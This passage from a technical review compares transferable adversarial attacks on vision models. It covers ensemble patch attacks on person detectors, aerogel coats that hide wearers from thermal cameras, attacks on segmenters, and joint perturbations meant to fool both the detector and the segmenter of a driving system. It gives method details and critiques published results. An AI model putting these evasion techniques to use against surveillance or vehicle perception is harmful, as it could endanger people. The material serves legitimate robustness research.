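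$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big]$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. The bound assumes that sharpness and distance are uncorrelated across models. It suggests looking for a point where the loss is flat and which lies close to a minimum of every surrogate.

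Each update has three steps:

1. The attacker moves the input slightly in the direction that raises the ensemble's loss. Continuing from this worse point favours flat regions, where a small move does little harm.
2. From there, the attacker lowers each surrogate's loss in turn by a small step, after dividing its gradient by its length. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that this favours points where the surrogates' gradients agree.
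3. The total movement gives the direction of the actual update.

Dividing by the length also removes differences in the scale of the losses, which EBAD handles with its balancing formula.

For detectors, they trained patches on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 with the INRIA dataset, a standard collection of photographs of people, and tested the patches on six other detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv4, the small "tiny" versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN and SSD. The averages below cover only those six, while the paper's averages also include the two surrogates.

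| Patch | Average mAP on the six left-out detectors |
|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 54.9 |
| YOLOv5 alone | 41.1 |
| Both, plain sum of losses | 37.4 |
| Both, common-weakness attack | 12.4 |

Training on a second detector by adding its loss to the first detector's lowered the average mAP by less than 4 points, and the new optimizer lowered it by another 25. The attack was strongest on the four YOLO versions, with mAPs between 6.6 and 11.1, and weaker on Faster R-CNN (14.4) and SSD (25.6).

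However, the experiment doesn't include a patch trained on YOLOv5 alone with the same optimizer. The optimizer's uphill step before each descent step also works with a single model, so some of the 25 points may not depend on the ensemble.

### Varying one detector to imitate an ensemble

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one detector. Their starting point was the similarity between training a patch and training a model. A model overfits when it sees too few images, and a patch overfits when it sees too few detectors. They therefore adapted three standard remedies for overfitting:

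- **Images:** they randomly crop, rotate and recolour the photographs within natural limits.
- **Detector:** they use ShakeDrop, which alters the detector's residual blocks, the units that add a correction to their own input. About half the time a block works normally, and otherwise ShakeDrop multiplies its correction by a random number between 0 and 2. Each training step thus attacks a slightly different detector.
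- **Patch:** they blank out a random square of the patch 90% of the time, so that its effect can't depend on one small area.

With YOLOv2 as the only surrogate, the baseline AdvPatch, an earlier patch method, reduced the average mAP of seven other detectors to 36.5, and T-SEA reduced it to 9.2. Huang, Chen and colleagues got most of this improvement from two ordinary training changes, lowering the learning rate more gradually and using a smaller patch, which alone brought the average down to 16.6. The three remedies accounted for the remaining 7.4 points.

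The choice of surrogate had an even larger effect. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the eight detectors as the surrogate. The average mAP on the other seven was lowest with YOLOv2 (9.2) and Faster R-CNN (10.9) and highest with YOLOv3 (40.3) and its tiny version (47.9).

The common-weakness study followed T-SEA's set-up and used the same eight detectors, so their results can be compared roughly. The common-weakness attack trained on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 and scored 12.4 on the other six detectors, where a lower score means a stronger attack. On the same six, T-SEA scored 20.1 when trained on YOLOv5 alone and 37.3 when trained on YOLOv3 alone, which supports using an ensemble. But T-SEA trained on YOLOv2 alone did better than the common-weakness attack on the five detectors that neither had trained on, with an average of 10.6 against 13.6. One well-chosen detector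 could therefore match two less suitable ones.

An attacker who has several detectors can look for the one whose patches transfer best without querying the target, by training a patch on each detector and testing it on the others. This test would have favoured YOLOv2 both in this experiment and in the one by Wu and colleagues.

### Weights that change during training

The studies so far gave each detector a fixed weight. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, instead adjust the weights as the patch improves:

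$$\min_P \; \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, L_i(P) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Big\|w - \frac{1}{K}\Big\|_2^2$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. $L_i$ is the confidence with which detector $i$ still finds people. Training alternates between improving the patch with the weights held fixed and moving the weights towards the detectors with the highest loss. The last term pulls the weights back towards equality. If $\gamma$ is 0, all the weight tends to go to the detector with the highest loss, and if $\gamma$ is very large, the method becomes a plain average of the losses.

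Tan and colleagues showed the benefit of changing the weights during training most clearly on a badly matched pair, YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone. With equal fixed weights, the patch lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN to 50.3 but left YOLOv3 at 82.7, only slightly below its clean score of 87.0. With 95% of the weight on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN scored 76.5 and YOLOv3 scored 40.3. A split of 10% to 90% worked poorly on both, with scores of 68.9 and 66.1. Changing the weights during training lowered the scores to 47.1 and 45.1.

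That patch also did better on YOLOv2, which was not in the pair, with an AP of 59.6 against 69.9 for the best of the five fixed settings. But Tan and colleagues had chosen how fast the weights changed partly from results on YOLOv2, so YOLOv2 was not a fully unseen victim.

They also compared different ensembles on YOLOv4 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, neither of which was in any of the ensembles. The table gives the AP for people on INRIA photographs.

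| Patch trained on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | YOLOv4 (left out) | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.7 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 94.6 | 90.5 |
| YOLOv2 | 15.0 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 49.5 | 73.8 |
| YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 13.2 | 29.2 | 60.9 | 44.1 | 72.0 |
| YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | 59.6 | 45.1 | 47.1 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| All three | 27.9 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 70.9 | 75.0 |

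Adding YOLOv3 to YOLOv2 in training lowered the AP of the left-out detectors by 5.4 and 1.9 points. Adding Faster R-CNN as well more than reversed this. YOLOv4's AP rose from 44.1 to 70.9, making the attack weaker than the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone. Including one Faster R-CNN did not help even against the other Faster R-CNN.

When Tan and colleagues printed the patches on T-shirts and filmed people wearing them, the patch trained on the YOLO pair again hid the wearer more often than the patch trained on the trio, on each of the five detectors. Even on the VGG16 Faster R-CNN, which only the trio included, the pair's patch succeeded in 21.3% of images and the trio's in 16.9%.

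### A rule that works the other way

AdvAD, a patch attack on driving systems from April 2026, also adapts the weights. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, start from equal weights, update each one by

$$\alpha_m^{(t+1)} = \alpha_m^{(t)} - \eta\, \frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial \alpha_m^{(t)}}$$

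and then normalize them. The ensemble loss is $\sum_m \alpha_m L_m$, so its derivative with respect to $\alpha_m$ is just $L_m$. Every weight therefore falls by $\eta L_m$, and the detector with the highest loss loses the most weight. Because a high loss means that the detector still sees the object, the rule shifts effort towards detectors that the patch already fools. DOEPatch does the opposite.

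For example, suppose two detectors have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.8 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.1. AdvAD lowers the weights to 0.42 and 0.48, which become 0.47 and 0.53 if the attacker divides them by their sum. DOEPatch raises the weights to 0.58 and 0.52, then moves them to 0.53 and 0.47 so that they sum to 1.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues introduced the rule to stop models with large losses from dominating. That makes sense when a detector's loss is large only because of its scale, but the rule also reduces the weight of a detector whose loss is large because it is hard to fool. If the losses stayed the same, repeated updates would eventually take all the weight away from the harder detector.

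The adaptive weighting rule made almost no difference. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and tested on COCO photographs. Without the adaptive weights, the mAP rose by 0.3 points on YOLOv5, 0.4 on Faster R-CNN and 0.1 on SSD, the only detector outside the ensemble. Their ablation doesn't support their claim that adaptive weighting is important.

The full AdvAD method lowered SSD's mAP more than its baselines did. On COCO it reduced mAP to 32.1, compared with 37.5 for AdvPatch and 40.1 for T-SEA, both trained on YOLOv5 alone. On VOC the three scores were 26.3, 28.8 and 32.8. T-SEA did worse than AdvPatch on both datasets, although Huang, Chen and colleagues had found it much more effective than AdvPatch on COCO photographs of people. The ranking of patches evidently depends on the test conditions, so a small lead is weak evidence that one patch is better than another.

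AdvAD's results for other ensembles are just as irregular. The patch trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD lowered YOLOv5's mAP to 28.2, while the patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD lowered it only to 33.1, so the patch trained without YOLOv5 attacked it better. Adding SSD to the chosen pair lowered SSD's mAP by only 1.4 points, to 30.7, although the patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD had lowered it to 21.0. The weighting rule may have given SSD little weight in the three-detector ensemble, but Zhu, Zhou and colleagues do not report the final weights.

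### Clothing that hides people from thermal cameras

The largest gain from an ensemble comes from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, August 2026). They fixed 36 squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside a coat. The squares appear black in a thermal image, while the coat looks ordinary to the eye. Training changes only the position and angle of each square, a total of 108 numbers, compared with 270,000 for a coloured patch of 300 by 300 pixels.

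One study trained one pattern on YOLOv9 and another on Deformable DETR, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN together. The ensemble loss is the unweighted sum of each detector's highest confidence score for the person. These scores all range from 0 to 1, which probably avoided the imbalance that training losses cause.

They then tested both patterns on nine detectors outside the ensemble. The table gives the share of simulated people each detector missed.

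| Left-out detector | Pattern trained on YOLOv9 | Pattern trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| DETR | 29.8% | 81.0% |
| DINO | 26.3% | 70.5% |
| DDQ | 27.5% | 75.2% |
| DAB-DETR | 30.8% | 73.4% |
| YOLOv7 | 54.0% | 78.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 58.4% | 80.3% |
| YOLOv11 | 50.3% | 76.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 43.4% | 72.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.1% | 70.4% |

The average rose from 40% to 75%. It rose most, by an average of 46 points, for the first four detectors, which belong to the DETR family, because the patch trained on YOLOv9 alone had transferred to them worst. All nine detectors have a close relative in the ensemble, so the test includes no wholly unfamiliar design.

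The gain carried over to real coats, though at a lower level. When volunteers wore the coats in front of a thermal camera, the ensemble pattern hid them from DINO in 57.3% of images, compared with 18.6% for the YOLOv9 pattern. For YOLOv8, the figures were 68.3% and 50.1%.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Zhu, Huang and colleagues tried only YOLOv9 as a single surrogate. Other patch studies show that the choice of surrogate can matter a lot, and a pattern trained only on Faster R-CNN or Deformable DETR might have transferred better.

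The study also lacks controls on the nine detectors. It found that the simulated person was hidden from YOLOv9 4.7% of the time in ordinary clothing and 38.2% with randomly placed squares, but it reports no such figures for the others. A person counted as hidden if no matching box scored above 0.7, which is a high threshold. Some detectors give lower scores than others, so a few may miss many people even in ordinary clothes.

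### When more detectors weaken the patch

The defence in *AdROD* (August 2026) is a test of larger ensembles because it runs ten generated detectors at once. For every frame, it uses random numbers to make new variants of a YOLO detector, each of which shuffles the image's pixels within 4×4 blocks in its own order. An attacker who knows the method can also generate variants and train a patch on them together with the original detector.

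Wu and colleagues, who built the defence, trained such patches for stop signs and gave the attacker three levels of knowledge about the system. They are a different group from the one that tested patches in 2019. The table gives the range of success rates across these levels. In the first row, the attacker has only the original detector.

| Patch trained on | Success against the original detector | Success against the full defence |
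|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Original and two variants | 62.1–62.8% | 24.1–25.7% |
| Original and ten variants | 22.2–32.6% | 15.3–18.4% |

Two variants made the patch somewhat better at beating the defence. Ten made it worse than a patch trained without any variants.

The middle column supports the explanation in *AdROD* that one patch is hard to fit to so many models. An overfitted patch works well on the detectors it was trained on and badly on others, and adding detectors to the training can help. But the patch trained on ten variants did badly even on the original detector, which was one of them. Some of that drop may reflect the original detector's smaller share of the loss, but the success rate against the full defence fell as well. The patch no longer fitted its own ensemble, a problem that adding more detectors can't fix.

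Ten is not a general limit on the size of an ensemble. These variants conflict by design, since they all come from a single YOLO model and were trained to differ, each with its own scrambling of the pixels. Ordinary detectors may have more weaknesses in common, and the thermal study found a large gain with three quite different ones. But a similar problem appeared in DOEPatch with only three detectors. Adding Faster R-CNN to its YOLO pair weakened the patch against both YOLO models, raising the AP from 13.2 to 27.9 on YOLOv2 and from 29.2 to 45.4 on YOLOv3, although both were still in the ensemble.

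An attacker can detect this problem without querying the victim by testing the patch on the surrogates each time the ensemble grows. If the patch starts to fail on them, the attacker would probably do better to remove the detector that conflicts with the rest or train separate patches for different groups of detectors.

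## Ensembles of segmenters, and one perturbation for both tasks

Much of the difficulty in attacking several detectors at once comes from their different training losses. Segmenters largely avoid it, because most of them learn to classify each pixel with the same cross-entropy loss. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, the loss is

$$L(f(x), y) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x)_i,\, y_i\big)$$

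where $f(x)_i$ is the model's prediction for pixel $i$ and $y_i$ is that pixel's label. Dividing by the number of pixels keeps the loss on the same scale for any image size, so segmenters with the same set of classes usually have similar losses.

Cai and colleagues found this for the surrogates in EBAD and concluded that balancing matters less for segmenters than for detectors. If two segmenters have losses of 8 and 10 for a chosen target, the balancing formula gives them weights of 1.125 and 0.9. That is a ratio of 1.25 to 1, compared with nearly 60 to 1 for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They report no segmenter results without balancing, so the exact effect of balancing on segmenters is unknown.

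Segmenters have a different imbalance, among the pixels of a single model. For one pixel, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label vector. This gradient is close to zero when the model is confidently right and large when it is wrong. In an untargeted attack, the pixels that the model already misclassifies therefore supply most of the gradient, and those it still classifies correctly have little influence. SegPGD, an attack designed for segmenters, multiplies the loss of the correct pixels by $1-\lambda$ and the loss of the wrong ones by $\lambda$, and changes $\lambda$ as the attack proceeds.

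This reweighting did not help perturbations transfer in a test in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The test used perturbations made on a DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone to attack DeepLabV3+, a refined version, with a ResNet-101 backbone. On Cityscapes, PGD reduced the second model's mIoU to 29.9, while SegPGD reduced it only to 35.5.

### The EBAD experiments on segmenters

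Cai and colleagues took their models from MMSegmentation, an open-source library from the same project as MMDetection. The ensemble starts with FCN, then adds UPerNet, PSANet, GCNet, ANN and EncNet in that order. All six have ResNet-50 backbones. The four victims are PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each with either a ResNet-50 or a ResNet-101 backbone, so two of them share the surrogates' backbone design.

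The pixel budget is 8, and the attacker has up to 20 queries per image. The table gives the victims' mIoU after untargeted attacks on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. The FCN row comes from the supplement.

| Surrogates | Queries | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | – | 77.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 77.1 |
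| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 0 | 3.4 | 24.2 | 5.1 | 25.7 |
| FCN | 0 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| FCN and UPerNet | 0 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| All six | 0 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| FCN and UPerNet | 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| All six | 20 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

On PSPNet with ResNet-101, the mIoU falls from 78.3 on clean images to 24.2 with one PSPNet surrogate, 4.9 with six surrogates and no queries, and 1.6 with six surrogates and 20 queries. The ensemble's advantage over a single surrogate is much smaller when that surrogate is an FCN, which alone lowers the same victim's mIoU to 6.9.

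### Why a single FCN does so well

The PSPNet row is a poor baseline. Its numbers are identical to those in a row of *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), so Cai and colleagues probably copied it. That study attacked different trained copies of the same four designs, which scored only 63 to 65 on clean Cityscapes images. The 24.2 and 4.9 therefore come from attacks on two different sets of models.

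The FCN row appears to use the same victims as the ensemble rows, so it is the better comparison. Relative to that row, adding five surrogates lowers the mIoU of PSPNet with ResNet-101 by 2 points, and using 20 queries lowers it by another 3.4 points.

A single FCN most likely does so well because its head is very simple. PSPNet and DeepLabV3 each add their own specialised layers on top of the backbone. A perturbation made on PSPNet can raise the loss by exploiting its pooling layers, which DeepLabV3 does not share. FCN has little besides its backbone, so a perturbation made on it has to damage the backbone's features, and the victims rely on similar features. This would also explain why adding UPerNet, which has a more elaborate head, raised the mIoU of PSPNet with ResNet-50 from 2.7 to 5.1. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

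The scores are also so low that small differences mean little. Suppose an attack makes a segmenter label every pixel "road", and road covers a third of the image. The IoU is 33% for road and zero for the other 18 Cityscapes classes, so the mIoU is 33/19, or about 1.7%. A model with an mIoU of 3% is therefore almost as useless as one that labels every pixel the same. On PSPNet with ResNet-50, the single FCN beat the six-model ensemble without queries, with an mIoU of 2.7% against 3.6%, but both attacks left the output nearly useless. The ensemble did better on the other three victims.

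VOC is a harder test and leaves more room for a difference. Attacking with FCN alone left PSPNet with ResNet-101 at 38.5. Six surrogates without queries lowered this to 24.3, and 20 queries lowered it further to 18.1, so the extra models contributed more than the queries did.

### Attacking one surrogate at many scales

Gu and colleagues looked for a way to transfer attacks from a single segmenter. They found that PGD on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone starts to overfit after about five steps, when the perturbation becomes more effective against PSPNet but less effective against other models. On an FCN with a VGG backbone, an older design without ResNet's skip connections, they saw no overfitting even after 10,000 steps, but transfer was still limited.

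They attributed the remaining limit to scale. Segmenters differ in how they combine small and large image regions, so a perturbation that works for an object at one size may fail in a model that processes the object at another. To test this, they made a perturbation on PSPNet at full image size and ran the same model at half size, where its mIoU recovered from 2.2 to 64.0.

Their solution, the dynamic-scale (DS) attack, differs from PGD only in that it resizes the attacked image and its label map by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step, then computes the gradient on the resized pair. The attack takes 1,000 steps, although it transfers well after about 200. Random resizing lowered the mIoU in the half-size test from 64.0 to 21.9, and more steps no longer caused overfitting.

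In the EBAD supplement, Cai and colleagues compare this attack with their ensemble on VOC images. The table gives the victims' mIoU.

| Attack | Queries | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS on PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 0 | 2.1 | 16.1 | 2.6 | 18.6 |
| DS on DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 0 | 2.3 | 12.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| Six surrogates | 0 | 7.3 | 24.3 | 6.8 | 24.6 |
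| Six surrogates | 20 | 1.7 | 18.1 | 1.5 | 17.6 |

Cai and colleagues emphasise that their attack improves on DS by 27% to 29% on the ResNet-50 victims, but this is a difference of about 0.6 points between scores that are already near zero. On the ResNet-101 victims, DS with DeepLabV3 as its surrogate beats their attack with six surrogates and 20 queries by 5.8 and 4.0 points. With PSPNet as its surrogate, DS is 2 points ahead on one of these victims and 1 point behind on the other.

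The DS figures again come from the earlier study. On VOC this matters less than on Cityscapes, because the two sets of ResNet-101 victims had clean scores within 2 points of each other.

DS also requires no more computation than the weight search. If each round of the search takes 10 gradient steps, 20 rounds on six surrogates require 1,200 gradient computations, compared with 1,000 for DS. An attacker could combine the two by randomly resizing the image while attacking an ensemble, but Cai and colleagues do not report that combination.

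### Newer attacks with one surrogate

Researchers have since found several other ways to strengthen attacks that use one surrogate. He et al. use the term "ensemble attack" for a combination of attack techniques on a single model. Their attack adds momentum to the gradient, resizes and pads the image at random, and smooths the gradient with a blur. They made perturbations on DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 and tested them on DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101. The mIoU on Cityscapes was 29.9 with plain PGD, 14.0 with momentum alone, and 8.9 with all three techniques.

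Park, Park and Shin (2025), in *FSPGD*, attack the surrogate's intermediate features instead of its output. Segmenters give very similar features to separate objects of the same class, such as two cars in different parts of a street. Park and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks repeat the same disturbance on each car, which makes the perturbation less varied and less likely to transfer. The loss in FSPGD has two parts:

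- The internal part lowers the similarity between places in the image whose clean features were alike, with a cosine similarity above 0.5.
- The external part pushes the features at each place away from what they were in the clean image.

The attack begins with the internal part and shifts gradually to the external part over 20 steps. This schedule works better than either part alone. Attacking features from the middle of the backbone works best, because early layers mostly represent texture and late layers are too specific to the surrogate.

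*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that segmenters use context. A model that recognises a motorcycle can use it to recover the rider, even if the perturbation has damaged the rider's pixels. To break these links, SegTrans divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random rectangle in each cell and blacks out the rest. Each attack step adds up the losses on five such masked copies, so the perturbation has to work on scattered fragments of the scene.

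The table compares these attacks with EBAD on PSPNet with ResNet-101, with a budget of 8. Each cell gives the mIoU on clean images and after the attack.

| Attack | Surrogate | Queries | Cityscapes | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 0 | 63.0 → 8.0 | 79.1 → 12.3 |
| FSPGD | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 0 | 65.7 → 5.1 | 78.4 → 22.2 |
| SegTrans | FCN, ResNet-50 | 0 | 61.4 → 8.7 | 78.0 → 13.9 |
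| PGD | FCN, ResNet-50 | 0 | 78.3 → 6.9 | 78.5 → 38.5 |
| EBAD | Six, ResNet-50 | 0 | 78.3 → 4.9 | 78.5 → 24.3 |
| EBAD | Six, ResNet-50 | 20 | 78.3 → 1.6 | 78.5 → 18.1 |

On VOC, DS and SegTrans do better with one surrogate and no queries than EBAD with six surrogates and 20 queries, and FSPGD does better than EBAD without queries. On Cityscapes, EBAD with queries is ahead, although its victims also had higher clean scores. The rows come from four studies with different trained models, so gaps of a few points are unreliable. Results for the same attack can differ widely between studies. Plain PGD, transferred from PSPNet with ResNet-50 to PSPNet with ResNet-101 on VOC, left an mIoU of 37.1 in the study by Gu and colleagues and 54.7 in the study by Park and colleagues, partly because Gu and colleagues stopped at five steps, before overfitting set in, while Park and colleagues took 20.

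Song and colleagues also ran EBAD on the same victims as SegTrans, and SegTrans removed 8.55 more mIoU points on average. On VOC, with FCN as the listed surrogate and DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 as the victim, SegTrans removed 62.6 points, EBAD removed 49.9 and PGD removed 37.9.

This lead is hard to interpret because Song and colleagues do not give the number of surrogates or queries in their EBAD runs and list each result under a single surrogate. EBAD with one surrogate and no queries is just PGD, yet it beat PGD by 12 points here, so it must have used more surrogates, some queries, or both. It processed 1.0 image per second, against 2.4 for PGD. That speed would fit two or three surrogates without a weight search, because 20 rounds of crafting would have been far slower.

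The perturbations also differ in strength, although both were limited to 8 levels per pixel. The peak signal-to-noise ratio was about 38 dB for EBAD and 30.6 dB for SegTrans, which correspond to typical changes of 3.2 and 7.5 levels per pixel. SegTrans changed nearly every pixel by almost the full limit. Some of the gap may come from this difference in strength.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) propose BMAT in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*. While the attack raises the surrogate's loss, BMAT makes small temporary changes to the surrogate's weights to lower it, so the perturbation has to fool a more resistant model. BMAT also learns a good starting perturbation before the main attack.

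### Queries without any surrogate

An attacker can also degrade a segmenter's output with a few dozen queries and no surrogate. Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024) introduced the Discrete Linear Attack in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. The attack uses only the victim's predicted label for each pixel.

Unlike a label-only classifier, a segmenter lets the attacker see gradual progress. It returns hundreds of thousands of labels, and the attacker can compute the mIoU of the image from them after every query. A small drop shows that the last change helped. The attack uses this score in two phases:

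1. For the first fifth of the queries, the attacker adds random stripes. Every row of pixels, or every column, moves up or down by the full budget of 8. The attacker keeps the pattern that gives the lowest mIoU.
2. For the remaining queries, the attacker reverses the sign of the whole pattern, then of each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps every reversal that lowers the mIoU further.

The attacker needs correct labels for the image to compute the score. The victim's output on the clean image could replace them, but this would take one more query.

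On 150 Cityscapes images, 50 queries lowered the mIoU of PSPNet from 77.8 to 2.1 and that of DeepLabV3 from 77.7 to 1.8. Square Attack, with the same number of queries, left PSPNet at 48.5. Another 150 queries lowered PSPNet's score by less than 0.1. SegFormer, which has a transformer backbone, was more resistant. Its mIoU fell from 80.4 to 18.9 after 10 queries and to 18.1 after 50. The first phase of a 10-query attack consists of two random patterns, so stripes at full strength must cause most of the drop in mIoU.

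The ensemble's advantage is small for untargeted attacks on street scenes. With six surrogates and 20 queries, EBAD lowered the two PSPNets to 0.9 and 1.6. The Discrete Linear Attack reached 2.1 with 50 queries and no surrogates. It was weaker on ADE20K, a more varied dataset with 150 classes, where it lowered PSPNet from 37.7 to 10.2. Cai and colleagues did not test EBAD on that dataset.

The attack also shows that weight search could run on a segmenter that returns only labels. The attacker would keep the weights that give the lowest mIoU or, for a targeted attack, the weights that cause the most pixels to be labeled as the target class. Cai and colleagues base their search on the victim's loss, which requires confidences, and do not test a version that uses only labels.

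### Relabelling a region

Targeted attacks are a better test of an ensemble because the attacker has to turn the image's largest region into one particular, unlikely class, not just scramble the output. Cai and colleagues choose that class by finding the least likely class for each pixel in the region and taking the most common one. In the supplement's example they do this with the FCN surrogate, so choosing the target class requires no queries.

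If the region is a road and most of its pixels have "building" as their least likely class, the attacker tries to make the segmenter label the entire road as "building". The table gives the pixel success ratio on Cityscapes, in percent.

| Surrogates | Queries | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (FCN) | 0 | 39.2 | 10.2 | 35.0 | 7.6 |
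| Two | 0 | 52.2 | 12.3 | 48.0 | 10.6 |
| Five | 0 | 52.2 | 23.9 | 51.8 | 16.1 |
| Two | 20 | 84.0 | 51.8 | 82.7 | 47.0 |
| Five | 20 | 92.9 | 69.1 | 89.0 | 69.7 |

With five surrogates, the attack relabelled between 16% and 52% of the region without queries, depending on the victim, and between 69% and 93% with 20 queries. Without queries, the average over the four victims rose from 23% with FCN alone to 36% with five surrogates. The 20 queries then raised it to 80%. Two surrogates with 20 queries reached 66%, much better than five without queries. Without queries, adding PSANet as the third surrogate lowered the success ratio on all four victims.

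The surrogates' own results suggest that better weights don't explain the whole gain from queries. When Cai and colleagues attacked FCN alone, with full access to it, they relabelled only 69.5% of the region on FCN. When they attacked FCN and UPerNet together and used 20 queries on a victim, the figure on FCN rose to 84.6%. Dividing the effort between two models should make the attack on FCN weaker, and no choice of weights gives FCN more influence than it has as the only surrogate.

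The untargeted attacks show the same pattern. FCN's mIoU was 2.4 when it was the only surrogate and 1.3 when it was one of two surrogates and the attack used 20 queries.

The simplest explanation is that the single-surrogate attack stopped too early and the search adds gradient steps, as the detector results also suggested. The second surrogate could also have steadied the gradient. The evidence for extra steps is stronger here than for detectors, because the plain attack had clearly not converged on a model the attacker fully controlled.

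### One perturbation for a detector and a segmenter

A driving system may run a detector and a segmenter on the same camera image and compare their outputs. To mislead both, an attacker needs a single perturbation that works on two kinds of model. Cai and colleagues tested this on 500 Cityscapes images, with RetinaNet as the hidden detector and PSPNet with ResNet-50 as the hidden segmenter. They ran targeted attacks with three ensembles:

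| Surrogates | RetinaNet | PSPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | Success rises with queries | Success stays low |
| FCN and UPerNet | Success stays close to zero | Success rises with queries |
| All four | 60% to 70% at a budget of 10, over 80% at 20 | 60% to 70% at a budget of 10, over 80% at 20 |

The figures for RetinaNet are shares of images, and those for PSPNet are shares of pixels in the target region.

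An ensemble of only detectors or only segmenters fails on the other task even when the backbones are similar. This is partly because the attack aims for a specific wrong label, and a perturbation that makes a detector report a traffic light need not make a segmenter assign the same label. An untargeted perturbation might transfer better between the tasks, but Cai and colleagues tested only targeted ones.

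The mixed ensemble adds all four losses. In one example, the detectors' losses fall when they label a car in the middle of the image as a traffic light, and the segmenters' losses fall when they give the car's pixels that label. In another, a bicycle becomes a train in both outputs. Because the two changes agree, a system that compares the outputs would find no contradiction. The attacker can only choose labels with a counterpart in both models' class lists.

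Weight balancing matters again here because the sum contains both detector losses and per-pixel cross-entropy. With balanced weights, each of the four models starts with a quarter of the total loss. With equal weights, a detector with a very large loss, such as YOLOv3, would probably dominate the perturbation, which would then have little effect on the segmenters. Cai and colleagues used balancing in the joint attack but did not measure its effect separately.

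At a budget of 10, the joint attack did about as well as the detector-only attack on RetinaNet and the segmenter-only attack on PSPNet. A perturbation has a separate value for every pixel and colour channel, which apparently leaves enough freedom to attack both tasks at once.

Cai and colleagues report the two success rates separately, so it is unclear how often one image fools both models. If 65% of images fooled RetinaNet and 65% fooled PSPNet, the share that fooled both could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Only that joint share matters to an attacker who has to get past a consistency check. They also do not explain how the weight search combines the outputs of the two victim models, even though the best weights could differ between them.

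Each task was tested on only one victim model, and both choices were favourable to the attack. PSPNet has the same ResNet-50 backbone as FCN and UPerNet, and RetinaNet was already vulnerable to perturbations made on Faster R-CNN alone.

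## Whether the results hold on architectures left out of the ensemble

In the few-query experiments on detectors and segmenters, the victim was never one of the surrogates. This is weak evidence of how the attack performs on unfamiliar models, because a victim can differ from the surrogates in one respect and closely resemble them in others.

| What is new in the victim | Example | What it may still share with the surrogates |
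|---|---|---|
| Head | RetinaNet, attacked with Faster R-CNN | Backbone, pretrained weights, training images |
| Backbone | A PSPNet with a MobileNetV2 backbone, attacked with ResNet-50 models | Training images, sometimes the head |
| Transformer design | DETR, attacked with convolutional detectors | Training images, often a convolutional backbone |
| Training data | A detector trained on a company's own driving footage | Architecture |
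| Adversarial training | A model trained on attacked images with the correct labels | Architecture, training images |
| Everything, as far as the attacker knows | A commercial vision service | Unknown |

### How unfamiliar the detector victims were

Cai and colleagues took the detectors for EBAD from MMDetection 2.24.1. The library offers most designs with several backbones, and neither the paper nor its supplement names the ones used. Faster R-CNN and all five victims have a ResNet-50 by default, and it is the only backbone available for DETR. If Cai and colleagues used the defaults, every victim had the same type of backbone as Faster R-CNN. If they chose ResNet-101 for some victims, those backbones were still closely related to Faster R-CNN's.

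All the detectors had also trained on COCO. The VOC experiments changed only the test photographs, and Cai and colleagues ignored any detections outside VOC's 20 classes. The results on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox and FreeAnchor therefore mainly test whether the attack transfers to new detection heads. DETR is a harder test because it puts a transformer between the backbone and the output.

### Why DETR is harder to fool

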